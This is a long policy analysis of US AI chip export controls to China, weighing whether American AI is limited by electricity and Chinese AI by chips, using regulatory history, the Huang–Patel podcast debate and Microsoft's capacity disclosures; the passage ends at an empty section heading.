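# US chip export controls when America is short of electricity and China is short of chips

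## Chips, electricity and export controls: the background

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the most capable AI chips to China, and until the end of 2025 its stated policy was to deny most applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, runs the system. The controls mainly cover accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia leads the market, and the Chinese company Huawei sells a rival line called Ascend. Officials based the policy on the premise that AI progress depends on compute, the computing power available for training and running models, and that a country short of accelerators will be short of compute.

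The premise leaves out electricity, which accelerators need to run. One reading of the race is that American companies now lack power while Chinese companies lack chips. If that is right, Washington is restricting exports of chips, which are scarce in China but no longer the tightest constraint at home.

### What an accelerator needs

An AI chip's processor does the arithmetic, but it needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips and place the stacks beside the processor, an arrangement called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so no large operator could accept one that spends 90 percent of its time waiting for data.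 The paper also cites an estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half of what an Nvidia AI chip costs to make. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply of HBM.

A further manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, calls its version CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Without both HBM and packaging capacity, a manufacturer cannot turn processors into finished accelerators.

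The finished accelerator then goes into a server, and the server into a data center with networking and cooling. Facility power is the electricity all of this uses, so it exceeds what the chips alone draw. To get it, the operator usually needs interconnection, the approval and construction that link a new power plant or a large electricity user to the grid. Chips meant for a data center stay in storage if the building is unfinished or has no grid connection.

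### Power-bound and chip-bound

A short formula captures the relation between chips and power. Let q be the performance of one chip, N the number of chips, P the facility power of a finished site, and w the power each chip needs with its share of the overhead. Then:

usable compute = q × min(N, P/w)

P/w is the number of chips the site can power, and the smaller of the two numbers in the bracket is the number that run. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips that need 1.5 kilowatts (kW) each, on a site with 120 megawatts (MW). Dividing 120 MW by 1.5 kW shows that 80,000 chips can run. The other 20,000 sit idle, and so would another identical chip. This operator is power-bound, meaning it has more chips than it has electricity and finished space to run them.

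An operator with the same 100,000 chips but a 200 MW site, which could power about 133,000, is chip-bound. Every chip runs and 50 MW goes unused, so one more chip adds its full performance q.

| | Power-bound site | Chip-bound site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on hand | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Facility power | 120 MW | 200 MW |
| Chips running | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Gain from one more identical chip | none | q |
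| Gain from one more megawatt | about 667 × q | none |

This depends on the chips being identical. Suppose a new model does twice the work for the same 1.5 kW. The power-bound operator can replace an old chip with a new one and gain q without using more power. Usable compute at such a site equals P × q/w, so for a given P it depends on performance per watt, the computation a chip delivers per unit of electrical power. A chip-bound operator can ignore w until the spare power runs out.

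The formula describes one site on one date, and a country is harder to classify. Idle chips in Virginia cannot use spare power in Texas unless somebody moves them, so national totals may look balanced while some sites lack chips and others lack power. Delays also complicate the classification, because a chip that waits six months for a substation delivers its compute late, which is a smaller loss than never delivering it.

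Published comparisons of the two countries often cover only the number of chips, N. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, for instance, projected 14.3 million accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. This threefold advantage in units understates the difference in performance, because the American chips are better on average. Analysts often correct for this by converting the counts into H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its performance relative to one Nvidia H100. Neither the raw count nor the conversion shows how many of the chips have power.

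### Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment

American policy has two parts, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave each a separate aim in its October 2022 rule. The agency controlled chips, and computers that contain them, to restrict China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, military planning, intelligence and surveillance. It controlled chipmaking equipment to limit China's ability to produce such chips at home.

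The controls on chips depend on the controls on chipmaking equipment. McGuire, a former government official who had worked on these policies, argued in testimony to a House subcommittee that Washington can regulate China's supply of advanced chips only as long as China cannot make them (*Protecting the Foundation*, 2025). By his figures, equipment accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, and five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world equipment market. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most important machine, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanner, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Without it, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has produced 7-nanometer chips on older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times, a slower method called multipatterning.

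In the formula, a chip control lowers the N that China can import and, by excluding the best models, the q as well. An equipment control lowers the N and q that China can manufacture. Refusing a chip license affects Chinese data centers within months, while refusing a machine leads to a factory making fewer or poorer chips years later. HBM falls between the two, since it is a finished component that Huawei has to buy or do without. American controls neither reduce the electricity available in China nor add to the supply in the United States.

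The US regulates much of this trade through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a foreign-made item as subject to US law if American technology or equipment went into making it. The rule lets the US restrict sales of South Korean memory chips to Chinese customers, for example. But coverage is uneven. McGuire complained that Dutch and Japanese companies could still service machines in advanced Chinese factories, including SMIC's, after American companies had to stop.

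### From October 2022 to the H200 decision

The equipment controls came first. The first Trump administration cut a Chinese memory maker off from American tools in 2018, persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to keep EUV scanners out of China, and restricted SMIC in 2020. The Biden administration then changed the objective. In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan (2022), then national security advisor, called for reviewing the premise that the United States need only keep a "relative" advantage in key technologies. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that, for advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

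The October 2022 rule followed within weeks. It required a license for any chip that passed two thresholds together. One was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with others, 600 gigabytes a second. The other was total processing power (TPP; the regulations say "total processing performance"), which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, write as:

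TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second, and b is the number of bits in each operand. A chip that performs 500 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. TPP does not account for electricity use, so two chips with equal TPP get equal treatment even if one draws twice the power.

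Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both thresholds, so the company made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These were much the same chips with the data link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by adding tests based on TPP alone and on performance density (TPP divided by chip area). Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less processing power than the H100 but kept fast memory.

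In December 2024 BIS barred the sale to China of HBM more advanced than HBM2, a generation that dates from 2016. It also added more chipmaking equipment to its control lists and imposed license requirements on 140 more entities, most of them Chinese. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to stop Chinese companies from getting access to American chips through third countries. The second Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

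By then the new administration had already restricted the H20, in April. It reversed that decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued on commercial grounds that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In August the government let Nvidia and its American competitor AMD sell lower-end chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought other industries might copy the arrangement. China's cyberspace regulator responded by raising security concerns about the H20 and in effect blacklisting another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

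On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China for a 25 percent surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip at the time, and BIS had until then reviewed applications to export it under a presumption of denial, which some lawyers equate with a ban. The government put the decision into effect in January 2026 by reviewing license applications case by case and collecting the 25 percent through an import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

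Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how much this narrowed the gap between Nvidia's best chip in the United States and the best it could export to China. Its top US model, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the previous best export, and 3.54 times that of the H200. The second ratio is the same as under the original 2022 thresholds. These figures compare the theoretical peak performance of single chips. They don't account for memory, where the H20 was comparatively strong, or for the number of chips a buyer in China would actually receive.

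### Three meanings of leverage

Officials and analysts often credit the controls with giving the United States leverage over China, and the word covers at least three different things.

The plainest effect export controls can have is denial, meaning that China has less compute than it would have had without them. The usual measure is the compute lead, which is the American advantage in compute expressed as a ratio, an absolute gap or a delay in time. These three can move in different directions. If both countries double their compute, the ratio stays the same and the absolute gap doubles. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough accelerators for at least one laboratory to match the leading American ones. On that view, the controls could hold down China's total and still fail to deny its best laboratory the accelerators it needs.

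The second meaning is delay, which was the subject of Sullivan's speech. CSIS saw the 2022 measures as an attempt to slow Chinese development dramatically, if not freeze it. Delay is measured here by the capability lag, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Restricting compute does not necessarily cause an equal delay, because engineers can make do with less. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a prominent model on a few thousand H800s and used software to work around the chips' slow data link.

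Analysts disagree about how long any delay can last. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from spreading to America and continental Europe. That is weak evidence about EUV scanners, which each have more than 100,000 parts. McGuire cites ASML's chief executive, who estimates that China will need 10 to 15 years to build machines as good as ASML's best. But ASML has a commercial interest in the question, and even if the estimate is right, the delay would still be temporary.

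The third meaning is bargaining, in which a government offers to lift a restriction in return for something it wants. In July 2025 Lutnick said of the H20, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). He was referring to an agreement under which China would resume shipping rare earth magnets to American manufacturers. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted Bessent calling the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", although a month earlier he had told Congress that there was no quid pro quo. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) objected in a letter to the Commerce Department that such deals erode the credibility of the controls and suggest that security measures are negotiable.

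Bargaining conflicts with the other two aims, denial and delay. Washington can win concessions only with a control that it is willing to lift, and lifting the control ends the denial or delay.

### The asymmetry as a hypothesis

University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* describes a United States that has chips and money but not enough connected electricity, and a China that has electricity but not enough chips. It reports that in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for northern Virginia's data centers, the time from a power plant's interconnection application to commercial operation grew from under two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025. By the paper's figures, China has about 3,400 gigawatts of installed generating capacity, about two and a half times the American total, but its domestic output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025 would complete only about 250,000 of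 Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators.

These figures, which the essay takes from other publications, make the claim plausible but do not settle it. PJM's eight years is the wait for a new power plant, and a data center may get electricity sooner in other ways. Installed capacity is what China's plants could generate at full output, and wind and solar plants deliver well below that over a year. America is power-bound if accelerators sit idle there for lack of electricity, and none of the figures measures how many do.

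The asymmetry is therefore best treated as two hypotheses, either of which may be false: that electricity limits the growth of American AI, and that chips limit the growth of Chinese AI. All three kinds of leverage depend on the second. Withholding a chip from a country whose AI growth is limited by chips takes away q, but if the country could not have powered the chip, withholding it takes away nothing, delays nothing, and gives the country little reason to offer anything in return for a change of policy.

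How a chip sale to China affects American compute depends on whether US companies are short of chips or electricity. If they are short of chips, as China is, the sale may be a case of diversion, meaning a sale that leaves US customers with fewer or later chips, in which case the United States loses compute that China gains. If they are short of electricity, the chip would have sat unused in a warehouse, so selling it doesn't reduce American compute. The US lead in compute still shrinks, because the chip runs in China.

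## Four views of what the two shortages do to the controls

People who agree that America is short of electricity and China is short of chips still disagree about what this means for export controls, and others reject one of these claims. Most of what they have written responds either to the December 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200 or to *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast episode in which Dwarkesh Patel questioned Nvidia's chief executive for more than half an hour about selling chips to China. Their positions fall roughly into four groups.

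| Position | What limits American AI | What limits Chinese AI | What follows for the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls bite harder | Chips or electricity (the argument works with either) | Chips | Keep or tighten them |
| The controls lose force | Electricity | Very little, since cheap power makes up for weaker chips | Sell China chips below the newest generation |
| Electricity is the main contest | Electricity and construction | Increasingly the same things | Treat them as a way to buy time, and build |
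| Chips stay scarce on both sides | Chips, with electricity a later or passing limit | Chips | Keep them, because every sale costs an American buyer a chip |

### The controls bite harder

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published soon after the H200 decision, McGuire argues for keeping the controls. He now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he held a technology post on the National Security Council under President Biden, so he is defending a policy he helped to run. He judges China equal to the United States or ahead of it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, which leaves computing power as the one foundation of the American lead.

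He then argues that China cannot fill the gap at home. He calculates that even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimates and kept expanding quickly, its output would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's that year and 2 percent in 2027. The compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If Chinese supply grows more slowly than that, the shortage gets worse, and chip controls matter more in 2027 than they did in 2025.

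The argument also assumes that China has powered data centers with room for more chips. Huang said it does, describing data centers there as "sitting completely empty, fully powered." *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's reply, "Imagine if China had the chips!" Wildeford's point is that China is limited by its supply of chips, so an imported chip would add its full performance once installed. Theo Bearman, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, contrasts this with the United States, where developers wait a long time for permits, power equipment and cooling. An identical chip might therefore start work sooner in China than in Virginia. Bearman concludes that Washington should tighten controls on every part of chip manufacturing.

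By McGuire's figures, American cloud providers invest about seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. He thinks the main reason is that the Chinese companies cannot get enough chips to fill such buildings.

McGuire also calculates that if Nvidia shipped three million H200s to China in 2026, about 9 percent of the computing power it makes that year, China would get more compute from them than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He assumes the three million figure and compares it with the 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the controls. Split evenly among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the shipment would give each company 750,000 chips. A data center with that many would be roughly three times as powerful as the largest in operation when he wrote, the Colossus site in Memphis run by Elon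 Musk's xAI. It would also need more than 1.1 gigawatts of electricity, at an illustrative 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the argument depends on China being able to supply that much power to a single site.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds that selling H200s to China could delay chips for American customers. The H200 uses the same kind of high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's newer and faster B200. If memory makers cannot expand supply in the short run, as IFP assumes, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 does more than twice the work of an H200, the United States would give up 1.7 times the processing performance that China gains. The rest of the case against the sales doesn't depend on this loss, because the H200s would narrow the American lead even if American companies had no power for the B200s.

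Wildeford says the whole purpose of the controls is to protect a lead, even one of 12 to 18 months, during a critical period. He and Patel both have cyberattacks in mind. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. The company had held the model back from general release so that others could fix them. A country that develops such a capability first has time to prepare. A country with more compute can also run more copies of the model, and Wildeford sees a huge difference between a thousand automated hackers and a million.

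Some who share this view think Washington is arguing about the wrong control. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that China's future compute depends on how many chips it can make and how many it can buy, and that the Trump administration has quarreled over chip sales while doing almost nothing about China's chip production. The newsletter points to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would apply equipment controls to all of China instead of to listed companies. The bill would also cover servicing for machines that Chinese factories already own, and give allied governments a deadline before the United States used its foreign direct product rule. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) observes that hardly anyone disputes the equipment controls. He thinks people are debating chip sales only because those controls have worked, since China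 would have little use for Nvidia's chips if it could make its own.

### The controls lose force

Huang accepts that America is short of electricity and that China has plenty, and he concludes that chip controls achieve little. He describes AI as a five-layer industry with energy at the bottom, in which a surplus of one input can offset a shortage of another. "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips," he told Patel, adding that the reverse is also true.

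Huang argues that power is so scarce in America that Nvidia has to get as much work as possible out of every watt, while an operator with nearly free electricity can use older chips. He considers China's 7-nanometer chips roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and says that developers trained most of today's models on Hopper. He also argues that because AI work divides well among many processors, a Chinese company could connect four or ten times as many chips and get the same result.

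Patel put the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at between a third and a half of an H200's, and Huang answered that Chinese companies use twice as many. If the 910C has half the performance and both chips need 1.5 kilowatts with overhead, an American site with 100,000 H200s needs 150 megawatts. To match it, a Chinese operator needs 200,000 of Huawei's chips and 300 megawatts. With cheap electricity, the operator can supply the extra 150 megawatts, but a manufacturer still has to make the extra 100,000 chips.

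Huang says China can make the chips. He pointed to Huawei's record year and, when Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, answered "Millions." He said that China also has plenty of HBM2, the older memory it can still obtain, and that Huawei, as a networking company, knows how to join weaker chips into one large machine. He later repeated the claim in public, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*.

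Huang's last premise is that manufacturing matters less than people think. He puts the total improvement from Hopper to Blackwell, the next generation, at up to 50 times, but credits better transistors with a gain of only about 75 percent. The rest came from chip design, networking and software. On that reasoning, China would miss only a modest part of the possible gains if it were stuck at 7 nanometers. Huang thinks China is strong in the other areas because, by his count, half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese.

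One version of the argument considers only prices. The electricity cost of a unit of computation is the price of power multiplied by w/q, the energy a chip uses for each unit of work. A chip with a quarter of the performance per watt uses four times the energy for the same job, so it is cheaper to run only where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. If an American operator paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a Chinese operator using the less efficient chip would have to pay less than 2 cents. This rule leaves out the price of the chips. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies it at least to inference (running finished models) and predicts that data centers will move wherever they earn the most.

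*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, published in December 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, reached a similar conclusion. It says that China has about a quarter of the world's computing capacity, against 44 percent for the United States, and that a surge of construction has left China with a surplus. It cites both Huang and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that power is a bigger bottleneck than chips. It warns against comparing single chips, because Huawei competes by selling very large systems. On this account, China doesn't need the H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best product.

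If denial achieves so little, its drawbacks matter more. ITIF argues that a ban on American chips gives the Chinese market to Chinese manufacturers, who then have customers, revenue and a reason to improve. Washington reopened sales of the weaker H20 in August 2025, and a month later the Chinese government told its companies to stop buying from Nvidia. ITIF infers that the American ban had been doing what Beijing wanted. It would therefore drop the 25 percent fee on H200 sales and make access to the Chinese market an aim of trade talks.

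The other drawback involves software. Developers program Nvidia's chips using a platform called CUDA, and Huawei's using one called CANN. Switching takes time, and ITIF expects companies that have switched once to be reluctant to switch back. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, and Huang worries that if those models run best on Huawei's chips, customers in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia will buy Huawei's chips to run them.

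Patel said he was playing devil's advocate, but he pressed Huang on nearly every step. He cited estimates that China has a tenth of the computing power of the United States, and said American labs therefore reach dangerous capabilities first. Huang replied that this would protect America only if China had no compute, and that China had already passed the amount needed for the attacks Patel feared. Patel denied that any such threshold exists. He said more compute trains a better model and runs more copies of it, so each additional chip helps. Huang asked him to concede in return that each additional sale helps the American technology industry, but Patel would not.

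Neither Huang nor Patel questioned that China has spare electricity. Huang concluded that this makes the controls pointless, because he treated compute as something a country either has enough of or doesn't. Patel treated more compute as always better, so he concluded that the spare power makes the controls valuable.

Patel also objected that Huang had said both that Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better and that China would do the same things without them. Huang saw no contradiction, since buyers with no better choice take what is available. He said Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. Smith asks why customers pay such high prices for Nvidia's chips if they could do just as well by wiring together cheap old ones. He also noticed that Huang described Chinese researchers as "limited in compute" when praising their algorithms.

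They also disagreed about lock-in. Patel pointed out that selling Teslas and iPhones in China had not stopped Chinese companies from taking over those markets. Huang answered that people can change cars easily but not computing platforms, citing the long life of Intel's x86 processor design. Wildeford thought this was Huang's best argument but still rejected the conclusion. He argued that the world already depends on CUDA and that China will build up Huawei whatever Nvidia sells.

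### Electricity is the main contest

Jason Hsu, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, welcomes the H200 decision for a different reason in his commentary *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*. He thinks the competition has moved to a stage where single chips are less decisive, but he does not claim that the controls have failed or that China has caught up.

Hsu argues that developers need the best chips to train a leading model, but not to deploy it in factories, logistics networks, government offices and military units. Less advanced hardware is adequate for deployment if it is reliable and there is enough of it. Hsu expects AI to change economies and military power mainly through deployment, so he thinks denying China a chip such as the H200 slows it for a while. He compares the effect to a speed bump.

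Hsu says China is held back by a lack of reliable electricity, data centers, cooling, networks, and organizations able to fit AI into their daily work. Huang and Wildeford both assume instead that China has powered buildings standing empty, in which case electricity and data centers cannot be its main problem. If Hsu is right, an imported chip might sit unused for lack of power in China, much as it would in America, and the controls would lose some of their effect because the chip shortage limits China less than both sides of the podcast debate believed.

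The dispute over what limits China extends to why Beijing has been cool toward American chips. Hsu thinks Chinese companies do not want to depend on hardware that Washington could cut off, as it has before. ITIF thinks the government is putting its own chipmakers first. McGuire thinks China almost certainly refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get something better. Huang says China has enough chips. All four explanations fit a refusal to buy, so the refusal alone is poor evidence of how short of chips China is.

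On the American side, CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, by Maryam Khan Cope, makes the most detailed technical case for putting electricity first. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could lower the voltage of transistors as they shrank them, so more powerful chips did not need much more electricity. Then lowering the voltage further began to cause leakage and errors. Manufacturers began using many processors at once, and computing power became tied to electricity again. Cope notes that even ASML, whose business depends on shrinking transistors, has warned investors that energy use could limit the training of AI models.

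She proposes "Watt's Law" as a rule of thumb for this period. AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which she would measure in tokens per joule. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and a watt is one joule per second, so the rule amounts to:

tokens per second = watts × tokens per joule

A site that draws 100 megawatts and produces one token per joule yields 100 million tokens a second. Ten percent more power raises that by ten percent, and so does a ten percent gain in efficiency. This matches the formula for usable compute at a power-bound site, P × q/w, except that q now covers memory, networking and software as well as the chip. The number of chips, N, does not appear because Cope assumes that operators can get them. She writes that "Power supply, not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on how fast new AI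 compute can come into use.

She wants to keep export controls, which she calls "time-buying tools", but says the government must combine them with building at home. If China learns to train models on larger clusters of weaker chips, she expects that the controls, which once stopped it altogether, will only raise its costs. The American advantage would then have to come from cheaper power, faster construction and better software. CSIS proposes a federal task force on AI's energy needs and suggests that allies with plenty of energy could host some of the computing.

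Hsu would refocus the controls on advanced training systems, computing clusters large enough to operate on a national scale, and military, surveillance and intelligence uses. He would also have the government set standards for using Chinese models in sensitive settings, since American developers increasingly build on models that Chinese companies give away, and chip controls cannot prevent that.

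### Chips stay scarce on both sides

The American half of the asymmetry is also open to doubt. Patel put this case to Huang before their interview turned to China. Citing the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, he said AI would take 60 percent of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer process in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC uses this process to make some of the newest accelerators.

With total output unchanged, raising AI's share from 60 to 86 percent increases its supply by about 43 percent. Taking the remaining 14 percent from makers of phones and other products would add only about another 16 percent. Any further growth has to come from new factories or from getting more computation out of each piece of silicon. New factories need extreme ultraviolet scanners from ASML, and Patel asked how anyone could double the number of scanners every year.

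Huang was unconcerned, telling Patel that the industry can remove any bottleneck in chip manufacturing within two or three years once suppliers are sure of the demand. His example was CoWoS packaging, which was notoriously scarce until TSMC doubled its capacity several times. He said that energy takes longer and that the shortage of plumbers and electricians is the hardest to fix. Patel said that other guests had told him the opposite and that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge who was right.

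Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and owns Nvidia shares, agrees with those other guests. He notes that Huang says he can expand his supply chain as much as he likes, but keeps failing to expand it enough. Mowshowitz thinks the interview shows that both men accept there is a shortage of Nvidia's chips. He expects power to start limiting chip sales within a few years and does not think it had mattered much before.

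IFP reports that the big American cloud companies say they cannot meet demand because they lack AI compute, and that they face growing backlogs of orders for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and its next generation, Vera Rubin. A company short of compute may lack either chips or a powered building to put them in. The backlogs are more direct evidence that chips are scarce, though a buyer may order chips long before its building is ready.

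There is more agreement that China is short of chips. Patel cited the founder of DeepSeek and the leaders of Qwen, Alibaba's model team, who have said that a lack of compute holds them back. McGuire adds that DeepSeek repeated this in the technical paper for a model it released in December 2025. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 also relied heavily on a stock of more than 2.9 million unpackaged chips that TSMC had made for it in breach of export controls, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

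If both countries are short of chips, every sale to China diverts chips from Western buyers, and Mowshowitz objects to the sales on that ground. As a compromise, he suggests that the government could discuss selling China the remainder once Nvidia can meet all Western demand. On this view, the controls would keep their full value for as long as the chip shortage lasted, however much electricity China had. Many who hold this view also believe that China's spare power increases the controls' effect. But if America were later limited by electricity rather than chips, Nvidia's American customers might no longer buy every chip it makes, and sales to China could begin under the proposed compromise.

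### The questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much Nvidia's revenue matters compared with national security, but most of it is about five questions of fact.

1. Which input limits the growth of American AI? Huang and CSIS answer electricity, and Mowshowitz answers chips. The useful evidence would be a count of accelerators waiting for power, set against a count of powered halls waiting for accelerators.

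2. What does a sale to China cost at home? IFP's ratio of 1.7 assumes that memory supply is fixed and that American customers could have powered the B200s they lost. If suppliers can make more memory, the cost falls. If the B200s would have stood idle, it falls to zero for as long as they would have waited.

3. How far can electricity make up for weaker chips? Huang's answer requires enough chips as well as enough power, and it requires that large numbers of weak chips work well together. Patel doubted the second point because older memory may deliver data almost ten times more slowly than the newest kind.

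4. How fast can each country end its shortage? Huang gives chip manufacturing two or three years and energy longer, but he was speaking of a supply chain that can buy ASML's best machines, which China cannot. If America connects new power before China can make good chips in quantity, the controls protect a growing lead. If China gets there first, they lose most of their purpose while American chips are still waiting for electricity.

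5. What does a lead in compute buy? For Patel and Wildeford it buys months of preparation and a larger number of AI agents at work. Huang thinks that China already has enough compute for the dangers they describe. Hsu expects the advantage to go to the country that puts AI to use most widely, in which case a lead in training could be worth less than the controls cost to maintain.

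## Is American AI growth limited by electricity or by chips?

Microsoft told investors in October 2025 and again in July 2026 that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether such a shortage comes from too few AI chips or too little data center space with power. Much of the evidence for a power limit comes from a single buyer, because Microsoft has said more about the cause than Amazon or Google.

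### Nadella's warm shells

The best-known evidence is an answer that Microsoft's Satya Nadella gave on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman, which the press reported in November 2025. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he was asked whether the industry might have a surplus of compute within two or three years. He replied that nobody can predict the cycles of supply and demand, and that his biggest problem was power rather than a glut. By power he meant "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power," and he said a company that can't do this may have chips in inventory that it can't plug in. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* also quotes him as saying "It's not a supply issue of chips" and "I don't have warm shells to plug into."

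TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* has "may" in its headline, but the article states as fact that Microsoft has chips sitting in inventory. The longer quotation roughly supports this, because Nadella began with a hypothetical and then said "that is my problem today." But he did not say how many chips were waiting, where, or for how long. He was also answering a question about overbuilding, and the head of a company that invests this heavily has a reason to talk about shortages.

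A warm shell is an empty data center building with the power and other services operators need to install servers. A company may lack warm shells because the buildings are unfinished, the grid connections are years away, or the transformers or cooling equipment haven't arrived. A new power plant helps only where generation is short and a line can carry the electricity to the site. All these cases count as power-bound, but Nadella's remark is not evidence that the United States generates too little electricity.

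### Microsoft's spending on processors and buildings

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had described the same problem on a call with investors on October 29, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). She said that for the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" to put processors in, not of the processors themselves. She had expected capacity to catch up with demand, but it had not, and she said Microsoft would remain short of capacity until at least June 2026, the end of its financial year. Yet she also announced higher spending on CPUs and on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells as accelerators.

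A company with a large stock of idle AI chips would have little reason to buy more unless it expected to have room for them soon. Microsoft did expect this, having added nearly one gigawatt of data center capacity in the last quarter of 2025 and about another gigawatt in each of the next two quarters. Its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which it plans to expand to two gigawatts, opened in April 2026, six weeks ahead of schedule according to what Microsoft told investors. Nadella's chips may therefore have been idle only temporarily, because they arrived some months before the buildings were ready.

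Microsoft also divides its capital spending into short-lived assets, mainly processors, and long-lived ones, mainly data center sites. The dollar amounts in the last two columns below are approximate because the company gives only rounded shares of the total.

| Quarter | Capital spending | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about half | $17 billion | $17 billion |
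| April–June 2026 | $41 billion | about two-thirds | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three-quarters | $34 billion | $11 billion |

The last row comes from The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled in a year while its spending on sites fell, so it seems to have put up the buildings first and to be equipping them now.

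Microsoft's accounts weaken that reading. Components became more expensive, so twice the money did not buy twice the processors. In July 2026 Microsoft also began to classify more of its data center leases as operating leases, which do not count as capital spending, so the last row understates what it committed to sites. The fall in long-lived spending between the first two rows came from finance leases, mostly for large data center sites, which dropped from $11.1 billion to $5.6 billion. These leases vary with when landlords hand over buildings, and without them long-lived spending rose slightly. Even after these corrections, Microsoft greatly increased its hardware purchases, a year after it said it had nowhere to plug some of its hardware in.

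The time new GPUs take to go from delivery to service is more direct evidence. Microsoft (2026) cut this "dock-to-live" time by nearly 50 percent in its largest regions over the year to June 2026. The number of chips waiting equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one waits. If deliveries to Microsoft grew in line with its spending on short-lived assets, by a little over half, and the wait fell by half, the stock of waiting chips shrank by about a fifth. It shrank by more if higher prices account for part of the growth in spending. Microsoft does not give the wait in days, and the measure could miss chips whose delivery Microsoft postponed because a site was late.

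### Full clouds and long order books

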